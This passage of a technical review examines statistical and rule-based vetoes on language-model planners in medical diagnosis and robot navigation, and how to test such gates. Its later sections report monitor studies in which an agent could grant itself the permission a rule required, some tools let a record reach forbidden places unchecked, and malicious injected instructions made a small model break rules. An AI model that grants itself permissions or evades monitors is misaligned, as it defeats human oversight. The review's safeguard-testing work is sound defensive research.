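| Noninvasive ventilation | 9 of 17 (53%) |

The paper reports this as a 97% relative increase in risk, but these counts give 116%. The paper's figure is lower because it compares the 17 patients with all 205, including the 17 themselves. Both figures are imprecise because, with only 17 patients, the 53% could plausibly be anything from 31% to 74%.

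The difference doesn't show that following Claude's advice would have kept anyone off a ventilator. The doctors may have chosen noninvasive ventilation for those 17 patients because they looked sicker, and sicker patients are more likely to need a ventilator whatever they receive first. Lu and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses and two measures of severity, but couldn't adjust for anything that wasn't recorded. They describe the results as exploratory.

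### Asking a language model for the probability

A hospital without a suitable score or prediction model might ask a language model how likely a disease is. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, using records from 660 hospital patients, some of whom had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure.

The researchers got probabilities from two language models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, in two ways. They either asked for a percentage, or asked a yes-or-no question and read off the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its next word. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on the same measurements and tested it on patients left out of the training.

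A common score for such estimates is how often a patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a patient without it. Guessing scores 50%. The language models averaged 50.9% when they stated a percentage and 49.9% with the next-word method. XGBoost scored higher on all three conditions.

The next-word probabilities were useless for a gate because they all fell between 32.3% and 33.7%. A cut-off at 30% would classify every patient as likely to have the disease, and one at 35% would classify none as likely to have it.

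The stated percentages were also badly calibrated. For heart failure, Llama3-70B's percentages were off by an average of 77 percentage points, compared with 10 for XGBoost. Adding the patient's sex to the prompt cut the error to 1 point, which is more a sign of instability than of skill. Only 11% of the patients had heart failure, so a model that answered 11% for everyone would be well calibrated but couldn't distinguish patients who had it from those who didn't.

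The language models did contain useful information. When Gao and colleagues trained XGBoost on the models' internal representations of the patient data, it did nearly as well on sepsis as XGBoost trained on the raw measurements. Comparing XGBoost with the language models was also somewhat unfair, because only XGBoost had been trained on data from this hospital's patients.

Both language models are now old, and later results are better. *DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, trained on hospital records and then calibrated, to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within a year. The model ranked patients about as well as XGBoost (73.7% against 73.1% on the test above), but XGBoost scored higher (0.211 against 0.146) on a measure that gives more weight to how many of the flagged patients develop diabetes. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral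 Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) found that ChatGPT's estimates of the risk of a complication after a brain haemorrhage had limited but acceptable calibration and tended to be too high.

A language model trained and calibrated on recorded outcomes could be a reasonable domain model, though XGBoost would be less likely to share the planner's errors.

### Keeping the probabilities outside the language model

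In Kesmen and colleagues' system, MoBayes, the language model only turns the patient's answers into structured findings and words the next question. A separate Bayesian module keeps a probability for each disease and picks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis. It gives a diagnosis only if the highest probability reaches a threshold.

Patients often hedge, so the system gives each answer a confidence weight c between 0 and 1. The module then multiplies the probability of disease d by

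c × P(finding | d) + (1 − c)

and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose flu and a cold are equally likely, and that 90% of people with flu have a fever but only 20% of those with a cold do. A definite "yes" to the question about fever (c = 1) raises the probability of flu to 82%. "I think so" (c = 0.5) raises it to only 61%.

Kesmen and colleagues compared small language models using MoBayes with larger ones from the same companies working alone. They also varied the source of the probabilities. Each row shows the share of 50 simulated patients for whom the top diagnosis was correct:

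| Source of MoBayes's probabilities | Small language model with MoBayes | Larger language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| About a million patient records | 78% | 60% (GPT-5.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 72% (GPT-5.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 | 64% | 70% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

MoBayes had a large lead when its probabilities came from records. Those records were synthetic and came from the same dataset as the test patients, so MoBayes had unusually good statistics for the population it was tested on. The lead disappeared when a language model supplied the probabilities, though the deficits of one and three patients are too small to show that MoBayes was worse. These figures don't support Kesmen and colleagues' conclusion that MoBayes outperforms the larger language models with both sources of probabilities.

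The Bayesian module still helped the small models. GPT-5.4-nano was right for 52% of patients alone and 70% when using MoBayes with probabilities from GPT-5.4. On another benchmark, AgentClinic-MedQA, MoBayes with probabilities from GPT-5.4-nano scored 76%, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. But MoBayes had a list of the possible diagnoses, which GPT-5.4 lacked, and some of the symptoms on MoBayes's list came from the benchmark's patient descriptions.

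This suggests that a veto depends more on real data than on the Bayesian arithmetic. If a hospital has to use a language model's estimates, taking them from a different company's model than the planner's may not help much. The probabilities in the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 tables had a correlation of 0.93 where both tables covered the same symptoms and diseases. That could be because both are right, but it means that one can do little to correct the other.

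### How often MoBayes withheld the right diagnosis

MoBayes also provides something rare, a count of how often a probability threshold blocks right and wrong answers. Kesmen and colleagues knew the true diagnosis of every simulated patient and reported results at a range of thresholds. Converting their percentages for GPT-5.4-nano with MoBayes into patients gives:

| Probability required | Right, given | Wrong, given | Right, withheld | Wrong, withheld |
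|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 37 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 31 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 28 | 4 | 11 | 7 |

At the strictest threshold, the system withheld 18 diagnoses, and 11 of those were correct. Whether that is too many depends on how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than withholding a right one. If it is nine times as bad, the 95% threshold is the best of the four, with a weighted error total of 47 compared with 99 for no threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the 50% threshold is best, but only slightly better than no threshold.

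The Bayesian module was withholding its own diagnoses, so this isn't quite a veto on a planner. The researchers could have tested a veto by having GPT-5.4 diagnose the same patients and blocking its answer whenever the module gave that disease a low probability. The sample is also small, and the thresholds would need testing on other patients.

Many of the errors began with wrong inputs. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 wrong diagnoses across six small language models. In 41 of them, the Bayesian module had received at least three findings that the patient didn't have, because the simulated patient had made them up or the language model had misread an answer. In only 16 cases, the table of probabilities failed to separate the diseases clearly even with every true finding supplied. A veto should therefore use laboratory results and vital signs taken directly from the hospital's records where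 possible.

### No test yet against patient outcomes

No published study appears to have tested a statistical veto on a language model's recommendations against patient outcomes. The closest work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which doctors treat partly with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model, trained on doctors' past decisions, that proposes several combinations of doses. A separate statistical model estimates the long-term result of each and always picks one, so it re-ranks the proposals rather than vetoing them. Both models learned from the same hospital records, so gaps or biases in those records could cause errors in both.

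Pei and colleagues used the records of people whose doctors had made similar choices to estimate how patients would have fared on the chosen doses. The estimated outcomes were better than those for the doctors' own treatment, but nobody treated a patient with the chosen doses. Records contain outcomes only for treatments that doctors gave, so the most unusual proposals, which a veto would be most likely to block, are the hardest to evaluate this way.

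Such estimates can also contradict each other. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) let three language models consult a simulator of how a patient would respond to different doses, then scored the resulting treatment by three methods, with higher scores being better. For Gemini 3 Flash, access to the simulator lowered the score from 8.17 to 4.05 by one method but raised it from 9.09 to 10.01 by another. The share of overdoses rose for all three language models, although for Gemini only from 2.58% to 2.60%. This is another reason not to assume that a planner with access to a domain model will use it well.

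Researchers have tested language-model advice and statistical warnings in separate patient trials. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial in Kenya in which some clinicians had a language model's help and others didn't. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had that help and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians didn't, not a significant difference. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial with 15,965 patients in which doctors received warnings about those whose heart tracings suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That trial didn't involve a language model, and the doctors could ignore the warnings.

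*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 patient visits at Kenyan clinics in 2024 and found harmful advice from the language model in 115 of them, or 7.8%. Clinicians kept 48 of these recommendations out of the final record, but the other 67 reached it. A veto would be most useful if it caught those 67. If it mostly blocked advice that clinicians already reject, it would do patients little good, even with a respectable catch rate.

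Measuring the benefit of a veto would take a very large trial. In the Kenyan trial, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the language model group. If a veto prevented a fifth of failures at that rate, researchers would need about 16,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomising clinicians instead of patients, as the Kenyan trial did, would raise that number.

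## What has been measured in navigation

A route can fail because the vehicle can't travel it or because it leads to the wrong place. A domain model could check for either problem, but the second is much harder to detect.

In *VLN on the Fly* (Tayar, Tommaselli and colleagues, 2026), a drone flies to an object that someone names, such as a chair. A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, picks the part of the camera image that contains the object. A program then checks that the spot lies inside the permitted flying area and plots a path around obstacles. The researchers replayed recorded images and asked the model to find a fire extinguisher that wasn't there. It correctly reported that it couldn't see one in 66% of its answers. When it did pick a spot, it chose the middle of the picture, where a trash bin was, 79% of the time. A flight to the bin could pass every check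 on the route and still end at the wrong object. The drone waits for three matching answers in a row, but this won't stop a mistake that the model makes consistently.

Checking whether a route is passable is easier than checking whether it was the right route to take, because the test is quick and repeatable. A robot can try the same staircase a hundred times, or thousands of staircases overnight in simulation. Whether the staircase was the right choice depends on what is at the top, which a mission may reveal only once. Choosing a destination is therefore much like mapping where a lost person might be, since a sensible choice can fail and records of outcomes are scarce.

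### Multiplying a preference by a probability

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early system of this kind built for a kitchen robot with wheels and an arm. For each action on a fixed list, a language model estimates the probability that the action is a useful next step, and a domain model estimates the probability that the robot would succeed at it now. Roboticists call the second probability an *affordance*. SayCan multiplies the two probabilities and carries out the action with the highest product.

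In a demonstration on the website for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, the language model favours "pick up the sponge" when the robot can't yet do so. The affordances reverse the choice, and the robot looks for a sponge first. With invented numbers, the calculation might be:

| Action | Language model | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

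The low affordance acts as a soft veto, because a high enough language model score can still overcome it. Here the affordance for finding a sponge is 18 times the affordance for grabbing at nothing, so the robot would grab at nothing only if the language model scored that action more than 18 times higher. An affordance of zero would be a hard veto. SayCan re-ranks the options, so it also chooses the replacement action. It gives "done" a fixed affordance of 0.1 so that the robot can stop when nothing else is feasible.

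"Do As I Can, Not As I Say" tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a replica of an office kitchen. Human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, compared with 67% when the robot followed only the language model's preference. In the real kitchen, 81% of the plans were correct and the robot carried out 60% of the instructions successfully. The affordances, which estimate whether the robot can complete each action, helped most with 11 instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, such as putting a can on the counter when it might already be holding the can. They raised the number of correct plans for these from two to seven, but made no improvement on the 15 instructions that spelled out what to do.

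Ichter and Hausman (2022), in *Towards Helpful Robots*, also give results for a weaker language model, FLAN:

| Language model | Correct plans without affordances | Correct plans with affordances | Reduction in wrong plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 38% | 70% | 52% |
| PaLM | 67% | 84% | 52% |

The better planner gained about half as many percentage points because it had fewer errors to correct. The affordances removed the same share of errors from both planners, whereas language models checking mathematics caught a much smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes than of a weaker one's. This result is encouraging for domain models, but it comes from only two language models, both now old. The reductions are net figures, so they don't show how many correct plans the affordances spoiled. Ahn and colleagues attribute 35% of SayCan's remaining errors to the affordances.

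SayCan provides less evidence about navigation than about picking things up. Its affordance for picking up an object came from a learned model, and the researchers had to rescale that model's scores by hand before using them as probabilities. The affordance for driving somewhere was a formula based on distance. The published formula contains a misprint, but it was probably meant to fall from 1 at zero metres to 0 at 100 metres. A counter five metres away would then score 0.95 even if a chair blocked the way. A conventional route planner handled the driving.

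### Scoring a path by its worst point

*VAMOS* (Guaman Castro, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) used a learned model to check the route itself. Its planner is a vision-language model trained on about 30 hours of recordings from several robots. Given a camera image and a goal position, the planner proposes several paths across the image. Because the recordings come from robots with different abilities, it may propose a path with stairs for a wheeled robot.

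Each robot has its own domain model, which estimates the probability that the robot can cross a given point in a given direction. The model's input is a map of ground heights that the robot builds with laser and depth sensors. To train the model, the researchers generated 1,000 patches of terrain in a simulator, sent a simulated robot across them and recorded where it got through. A path's score is the lowest probability at any point along it. The robot then takes the highest-scoring path or picks one at random, with higher-scoring paths more likely to be picked.

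This score is useful for ranking paths, but it isn't the probability of completing one. If a path has five points and the robot has an independent 90% chance of crossing each, the score is 0.90 but the chance of finishing is only 59%. The training data can also distort the probabilities. Guaman Castro and colleagues think the model works well partly because they could train it on equal numbers of successes and failures. On ground where nine attempts in ten succeed, an output of 0.50 from such a model would mean roughly a 90% chance of success, so a gate that blocked everything below 0.50 could block attempts with nearly a 90% chance of succeeding.

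The researchers compared the robots' success with and without the domain model, using ten real runs for each condition:

| Test | Successes without the domain model | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, ramp beside stairs | 6 | 9 |
| Legged robot, ramp beside stairs | 10 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar setting with obstacles | 2 | 6 |

Chance could explain either improvement because there were so few runs. The domain model made the legged robot take the stairs eight times instead of four, but this brought no benefit because both routes worked.

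Re-ranking can help only if the planner proposes at least one good path. Before the test with the ramp and stairs, the researchers gave the planner extra training so that it would propose both routes. The published selection rule has no minimum score, so the robot would choose a path even if every path led into a wall. A veto would let it stop instead.

VAMOS also completed 27 of 30 runs (90%) on six real courses, including a forest path and a route with a staircase. Successful runs could include up to two human interventions. The best competing system averaged 67%. This comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the domain model's contribution. That contribution may have been small on these courses because the planner ran at a low-randomness setting, which tends to make its proposed paths similar. The researchers gave the robot the goal's coordinates, so none of these tests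 measured whether it chose the right destination.

### When the domain model changes the plan

*World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (Buchholz, Carlucho and Petillot, 2026) gave the domain model a larger role. In its simulated missions, a language model lists manoeuvres such as "ascend" or "turn left", and a separate program works out how long each should last. The program uses a *world model*, which predicts how the vehicle will move by combining standard equations of vessel motion with a neural network that corrects them. It then applies *gradient-based planning*, lengthening or shortening each manoeuvre to improve the predicted result.

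They ran ten trials of each mission, with five missions per vehicle, in a simulator that included currents. These are the shares of trials in which the vehicle reached its goal:

| Method | Underwater vehicle | Surface vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's plan, unchecked | 0% | 0% |
| World model, scaling all durations together | 0% | 20% |
| World model, gradient-based planning | 100% | 20% |

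To succeed, the surface vehicle had to finish within one metre of the goal. With gradient-based planning, it had no collisions and finished about 1.6 metres away on average. Without the world model, it averaged 4.6 collisions and finished 8.8 metres away. The 20% success rate with gradient-based planning therefore understates the improvement.

The 0% for unchecked plans was easy to beat because the language model had no way to calculate how long a manoeuvre should last. Its plans failed even on the straight-line missions. The comparison therefore measures the value of good timing more than that of catching bad plans. The middle row also shows that a world model can be of little use if the program can't make the right kind of correction.

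The program changes only the durations, so it can't repair a wrong sequence. If the sequence contains no turns, a boat can't get around a turbine in its path. The trials barely tested this limit. Across 200 planning trials for each vehicle, the language model steered the underwater vehicle towards an obstacle four times, and each time the program avoided a predicted collision by lengthening a detour. An added veto could reject the sequence and request another if even the best durations led to a predicted collision.

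The study includes one veto, which applies to the domain model's side of the system. After each manoeuvre, the program recalculates the remaining durations from the vehicle's actual position. If the vehicle has drifted, the world model can wrongly predict that a much shorter plan will reach the goal. A guard therefore rejects any new plan less than half as long as the old one and keeps the old plan. On the tightest underwater course, the vehicle reached the goal in every trial with the guard and in 10% of trials without it.

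The world model also became less accurate outside the simulator it was trained to imitate. Its error in predicting the underwater vehicle's position after 60 seconds was 6 millimetres in that simulator but 1.05 metres in the simulator with currents. Extra training with currents cut the error to 0.42 metres. Nobody has tested the system at sea, where the errors could be larger still.

Some systems make smaller repairs to a route. In an example from *ScoutNav* (2026), the planner chooses a point in a doorway, but a motion check finds the corridor blocked after 2.39 metres. The program then moves the target to a reachable spot in the same direction without calling the planner again. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) describes a robot that checks each target with laser sensing. If the way is blocked, the robot tries 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the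 distance before stopping. It reached its goal in all five real trials, but five is too few to show how much these repairs helped.

### Checking the instruction before planning

A robot can also go to the wrong place because the instruction was faulty. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) tested a gate that checks instructions before planning begins. GPT-5.4-mini gives each instruction three scores from 0 to 1, one each for ambiguity, mentioning things that don't exist and contradicting the map. A fixed rule then determines whether the system accepts the instruction, asks for clarification or rejects it.

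The rule combines the scores into a weighted average but also sets a separate limit for each score. Suppose someone asks the robot to go to a piano in a home that has none. The scores might be 0.9 for a missing object and 0 for the other two, which gives an average of 0.36 with the researchers' weights. The average alone would lead the robot to ask for clarification, but the separate limit on the missing-object score makes it reject the instruction.

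They compared this system with a planner that used the same language model and the same tools for looking up objects on the map. This planner had no gate, but it could still ask for clarification or refuse. Converting the published percentages into counts gives:

| Type of instruction | Number | Correct decisions with the gate | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95 | 75 | 82 |
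| Ambiguous | 41 | 36 | 24 |
| Names a missing object | 40 | 33 | 37 |
| Contradicts the map | 30 | 29 | 26 |
| All | 206 | 173 (84%) | 169 (82%) |

The gate was much better at detecting ambiguity, but it blocked 20 valid instructions, up from 13. It also did slightly worse on missing objects, perhaps because looking up an object is more reliable than estimating whether it exists. A simpler language model planner, with no gate and no information about distances, made 175 correct decisions, more than either of the other two systems.

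The overall result depends heavily on the share of faulty instructions, which was more than half in the test. If only one in ten were faulty and the rates stayed the same, then for every 1,000 instructions the gate would block about 66 more valid ones and make about ten more correct decisions on faulty ones.

The system with the gate also produced fewer correct plans for valid multi-step instructions than the system without it (26 of 61 compared with 40). Sobczak and colleagues attribute this drop to the gated system's caution, but it accepted only four fewer of these instructions, so blocking can explain at most four of the 14 lost plans if the planner otherwise behaved the same way. Differences in the planner's prompt or random variation between runs may explain the rest.

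The same language model scores the instruction and plans the route, so this gate isn't an independent domain model. No one has shown that its scores are calibrated probabilities. The test used only written instructions for one imaginary home, with no robot.

### Rules without probabilities

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate written in about 250 lines of ordinary code. The gate tracks what a household robot has found, what it is holding and which containers are open. If a plan includes taking a potato from a closed fridge, the gate blocks that step and a language model rewrites the faulty part of the plan. Checking a plan takes about a hundredth of a millisecond.

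The researchers added this gate to four planners and measured how much it increased the share of steps that a simulator accepted:

| Planner | Increase | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Plans in one attempt, with no checks | 0.107 | Yes |
| Reasons step by step | 0.081 | No (p = 0.09) |
| Divides the task into smaller goals | 0.041 | No |
| SAGE's own planner, which already checks its plans | 0.016 | No |

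This is consistent with the earlier calculation for improving planners. However, the test used only 38 tasks, so it can't rule out a benefit for the more structured planners, especially the second.

The gate blocked 206 actions. Bui and colleagues describe these as unsafe, but the count includes any action whose preconditions weren't met, such as picking up an object before finding it. Many would probably have failed without doing harm. The increase in accepted steps is better evidence than the number blocked, because the gate had no access to the simulator's responses. But the researchers based the gate's rules on the simulator's list of actions, so the gate was unusually well suited to the test.

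SAGE was also tested with and without its checks on an independent benchmark of 305 household tasks. The checks raised the share of executable plans by nearly four percentage points for the two smaller language models but lowered it by 1.5 points for a larger one. They didn't make the plans more likely to achieve the goal.

Simple rules can also block too much on a real robot. In the main test of the drone that flies to named objects, 13 of 15 flights succeeded. Tayar and colleagues then made six flights towards the trash bin with obstacles in the way. There were no collisions. Three flights succeeded, and one avoided the obstacles but stopped just outside the target radius. In the other two, the gate never approved a goal, so the drone stayed where it was. Those vetoes may have been correct, because the vision-language model or the depth camera could have supplied bad goals.

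### Which checks are independent

These systems differ in whether they use probabilities, whether the checker is independent of the planner and whether anyone has tested them on real robots:

| System | Does the checker give probabilities? | Is it independent of the planner? | Tested outside simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Yes, after adjustment by hand | Largely | Yes |
| VAMOS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
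| Marine world model | No, it predicts one path | Yes, for the vehicle's motion | No |
| Instruction gate | No, it gives uncalibrated scores | No | No |
| SAGE | No | Yes | No |
| Drone gate | No | Partly, as it relies on the planner's confidence | Yes |

VAMOS has the strongest case for independence because its planner and domain model were trained on different data and use different sensors. The marine system was less independent in an extra test, where the language model that planned the surface vehicle's manoeuvres also identified obstacles on a map. If the language model misidentified a rock as open water, the world model would predict a safe passage. *Learning Language-Conditioned Traversability Representations for Adaptive Visual Navigation* (2026) describes a system with no separate checker. One vision-language model picks the goal and decides whether the robot can get there, so a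 single misreading could affect both decisions.

SayCan and VAMOS are the only two systems here that combine probabilities, a separately trained checker and tests on real robots. In both, the probabilities concern what the robot can do, not whether it is going to the right place.

*Efficient Navigation in Unknown Indoor Environments with Vision-Language Models* (Schwartz, Kondo and How, 2025) tested a system that chose where to go using probabilities from the language model itself. GPT-4.1 used a partial map of an office to estimate how likely each direction was to be the fastest way to the goal, and a conventional planner handled safe travel. Over 15 simulated runs, this shortened the average path from 42.0 to 37.9 metres, mostly by avoiding dead ends. An independent check on those choices would need its own estimate of where unexplored corridors lead, perhaps from the floor plans of many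 other buildings.

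## Testing the veto before giving it authority

A search team can't learn from published trials how often its own gate will be right, because that depends on its planner, map and terrain. It has to run a test that includes plans people have independently judged right or wrong. The drone trial had no such judgements.

### The test procedure

1. **Collect past cases with known outcomes.** Nobody should have used these cases to build the map or set the thresholds. MapScore, a project that scored probability maps against about 400 past searches, has put some of them online, and its Arizona, New York and Yosemite cases are free to distribute. But a planner may have seen public cases in training, so searches that took place after its training data ends are safer. For older cases, the team can describe the missing person to the planner and ask where searchers found them. If the planner knows, the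 case is no use.
2. **Rebuild the evidence as it stood at the time.** The planner needs the last known point, the time elapsed and the clue. If the records contain no clue, someone can invent one, but they must also decide who dropped it.
3. **Decide what counts as a wrong plan.** Experienced searchers should judge each plan from the same evidence, without seeing the map's score or the gate's verdict. The team should separately record whether the area contained the person.
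4. **Fix the planner version, prompt, map and thresholds.** If the team changes any of them after seeing the results, it needs new cases.
5. **Run the planner with the gate recording verdicts but not blocking.** The team should keep every run, including those where the planner gives up.
6. **Add plans with planted errors.** The team should score these separately from the planner's own mistakes.
7. **Count the four outcomes.** These are right and wrong plans, passed and blocked. The same data will fill in the table of joint failures.

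The team can also use a simulator to run each mission twice, with and without the gate. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) did this for software agents that arrange medical evacuations, in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*. Their work is a form of *run-time assurance*, the practice of checking a system's actions while it operates. Their safeguard uses written rules instead of probabilities, such as a rule that an agent may send a casualty's record only to approved facilities.

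In 400 simulated missions, a scripted planner that didn't know the rules broke them 77% of the time without the safeguard and never with it. But the share of missions that delivered the record fell from 100% to 85%, because the planner abandoned 60 missions when it could not reach any approved facility. Those refusals were correct, but counting only blocked violations would have missed the drop in deliveries.

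### Why planted errors can mislead

Planted errors are useful because real wrong plans are scarce and people may disagree about them. The team still has to check that the gate blocks a plan because of the planted error. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices* (2026), a language model had to write a physics program from instructions that contained planted mistakes, with no warning about them. The researchers counted a detection only if the model's log contained a description of the mistake, the name of the affected relation and a proposed correction. The equivalent test for a gate is to submit each plan with and without the error, and count a detection only if the gate blocks the faulty version and passes the other.

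Testing a checker on absurd errors can make it look better than it is. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a language model found 9 of 12 absurd phrases planted in documents, but only 6 of 12 claims whose meaning the researchers had reversed. The samples are too small to rule out chance, but a plan to search the wrong side of a river is more like a reversed claim than an absurd phrase.

Even realistic planted errors may be a poor guide to how well a veto will catch natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to notice errors planted in their working. In multiplication, the program that planted the errors could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of the models' real errors. The researchers then tested the trained models on natural errors from versions without this training.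 Gemma 3's detection rate in multiplication fell from 83% for planted errors to 20% for natural ones, and Qwen2.5's rate in small Sudoku puzzles fell from 94% to 8%. A map does not learn to spot errors in this way, but thresholds tuned on planted errors could also catch fewer natural ones.

Planted errors can also miss the main danger. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, simulated a rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a lunar base. In some trials with a conventional planner, they planted faults such as deleting the check before an irreversible action. Under a lax rule that allowed any action not known to be unsafe, the rover took a hazardous action in 7–8% of trials, however often they planted faults. When they replayed all 2,033 hazardous trials under this rule, none of the false assumptions came from a planted fault. In 1,405 of those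 trials, the rover had never checked the condition that turned out to be false.

Planted errors are therefore better for finding bugs than for estimating the missed-error rate. The test set should also include correct plans that look suspicious, such as a search across a river that has a footbridge. Kekatos and colleagues found a bug this way that their handwritten cases had missed. When a program generated random variations, the safeguard refused all 33 legitimate requests of one type.

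### Three baselines

A gate that blocks 40% of plans at random will, on average, catch 40% of the errors and block 40% of the correct plans. A catch rate therefore means little until the team compares it with the catch rates of other gates that block the same share of plans.

Suppose a test has 200 plans, 50 of them wrong, and each gate blocks 80. The results might be:

| Gate | Wrong plans blocked | Right plans blocked |
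|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 60 |
| Planner's self-criticism | 28 | 52 |
| Distance from the last known point | 32 | 48 |
| Map | 35 | 45 |

The map is clearly better than chance, as a random gate would almost never catch 35. Its lead over the distance rule is much less convincing. To test that lead, the team should look only at the wrong plans on which the two gates disagree. If the map caught eight that the distance rule missed, and missed five that the distance rule caught, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. The team would then have no good evidence that the terrain model improves on the distance rule.

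For the self-criticism baseline, the team can have the planner rate its own plans using the same evidence as the map, then block the lowest-rated 40%. If self-criticism does as well as the map, it may be the cheaper choice, unless the two catch different errors.

A weak baseline can make a safeguard look good. Kekatos and colleagues compared theirs with a simpler one that judged each action without remembering earlier ones. The simpler safeguard stopped three of nine missions designed to break the rules and wrongly interfered with three of nine legitimate missions, which is no better than stopping a third of missions at random.

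Their tests of partial versions are more informative. The full safeguard has separate rules for places, timing and the meaning of text. Seven of the nine violations got through with only one kind of rule, three with the best pair, and none with all three. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly compares its monitor with simpler ones, including one that checks only the current mission state. A search team could remove the terrain or the attraction of trails from its map and see whether the gate gets worse.

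### How many wrong plans are enough

If a gate misses a share m of wrong plans, the chance that it catches n independent ones in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. For m = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A team that sees no missed errors in 59 wrong plans can therefore say with 95% confidence that the missed-error rate is below 5%. A few misses are acceptable if the test is larger:

| Missed-error rate to rule out | Wrong plans needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
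|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The team has to choose the test size in advance. If the veto misses one error in 59 plans and the team then adds 34 more to reach 93, the test no longer gives 95% confidence.

A planner that is wrong 10% of the time will produce about 59 wrong plans in 590. The 531 correct plans would be enough to measure a false-veto rate of 15% to within about three percentage points. But many useful gates will miss far more than 5% of errors. If a gate misses 30 of 100 wrong plans, its true miss rate is probably between 22% and 40%, and the team can use that range in the cost rule.

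These calculations assume the plans are independent, but plans from one search often succeed or fail together. If each search supplies five wrong plans and the gate's results on them have a correlation of 0.5, 177 wrong plans provide about as much information as 59 independent ones. A team that wants separate results for toddlers and hikers also needs enough wrong plans for each group.

Published tests of safeguards for language model agents are often much smaller than this. The safeguard tested by Kekatos and colleagues missed none of the nine violations they designed, but they report that its true miss rate could be as high as 29.9%. Their larger test of 400 generated scenarios, roughly half of them violations, reduced the upper limit on the miss rate to 1.8%. However, all 400 were variations on seven kinds of scenario, so the lower figure doesn't cover new kinds of error.

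They also tested a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with malicious instructions added to its input. It broke the rules in six of 12 missions without the safeguard and in none of 12 with it. With so few missions, the true failure rate with the safeguard could still be as high as 24%. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes its four runs with a language model as illustrations of how the monitor works, not as evidence of how often it succeeds.

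### Testing the world model behind the gate

Run-time safeguards usually depend on a *world model*, the system's record of its surroundings. In the evacuation system, the monitors read only this record. As Zheng and colleagues point out, if it leaves out a pedestrian, later reasoning can be logically correct but wrong about the street. *PEACE* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a drone system whose planner gets information about the scene only from the world model. A series of bad snapshots can lead to a bad plan that the system's recovery mechanisms can't correct.

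A team should therefore test the gate with corrupted inputs. It could move the last known point by 500 metres, delete a bridge or label a marsh as a meadow, then count how many verdicts change. Huang and colleagues did something similar by giving their simulated rover false sensor readings. Their rule requires the rover to verify every condition by measurement, rather than rely on the planner's claims, before it takes an irreversible action. Under this rule, the rover took no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates of up to 2%. It took hazardous actions in two of 1,000 trials at an error rate of 5% and in four of 1,000 at 10%.

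In the more detailed simulation, 0.7% of all readings were wrong, but the camera that checked whether the gripper was holding something was wrong 4.7% of the time. The false readings were also independent of one another. A dirty lens that causes the same mistake every time could be more dangerous than these independent errors.

The veto should be tested separately with missing data. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) dropped a message or silenced one vehicle in a simulated surveillance team, then checked whether the monitor wrongly reported that all was well. But the test used the monitor's own output from a fault-free run as the correct answer, so it measured consistency more than accuracy. If a search map loses its river data, the gate should send plans to a person instead of treating the rivers as dry land.

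The team should also look for ways around the gate. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could put a casualty's record in a forbidden place without triggering the check. Their agent could also grant itself the permission a rule required. They fixed this by recording who issued each permission and ignoring any that came from the agent. A search team could list every command that can redirect a drone and confirm that each passes through the gate, then list every way the planner can alter the map.

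### Stages of authority

Zheng and colleagues separate what a component can do from what the system allows it to do. Space agencies already work this way. Huang and colleagues cite the Perseverance rover's navigation software as an example of autonomy that engineers approved in steps. A veto could gain authority gradually too:

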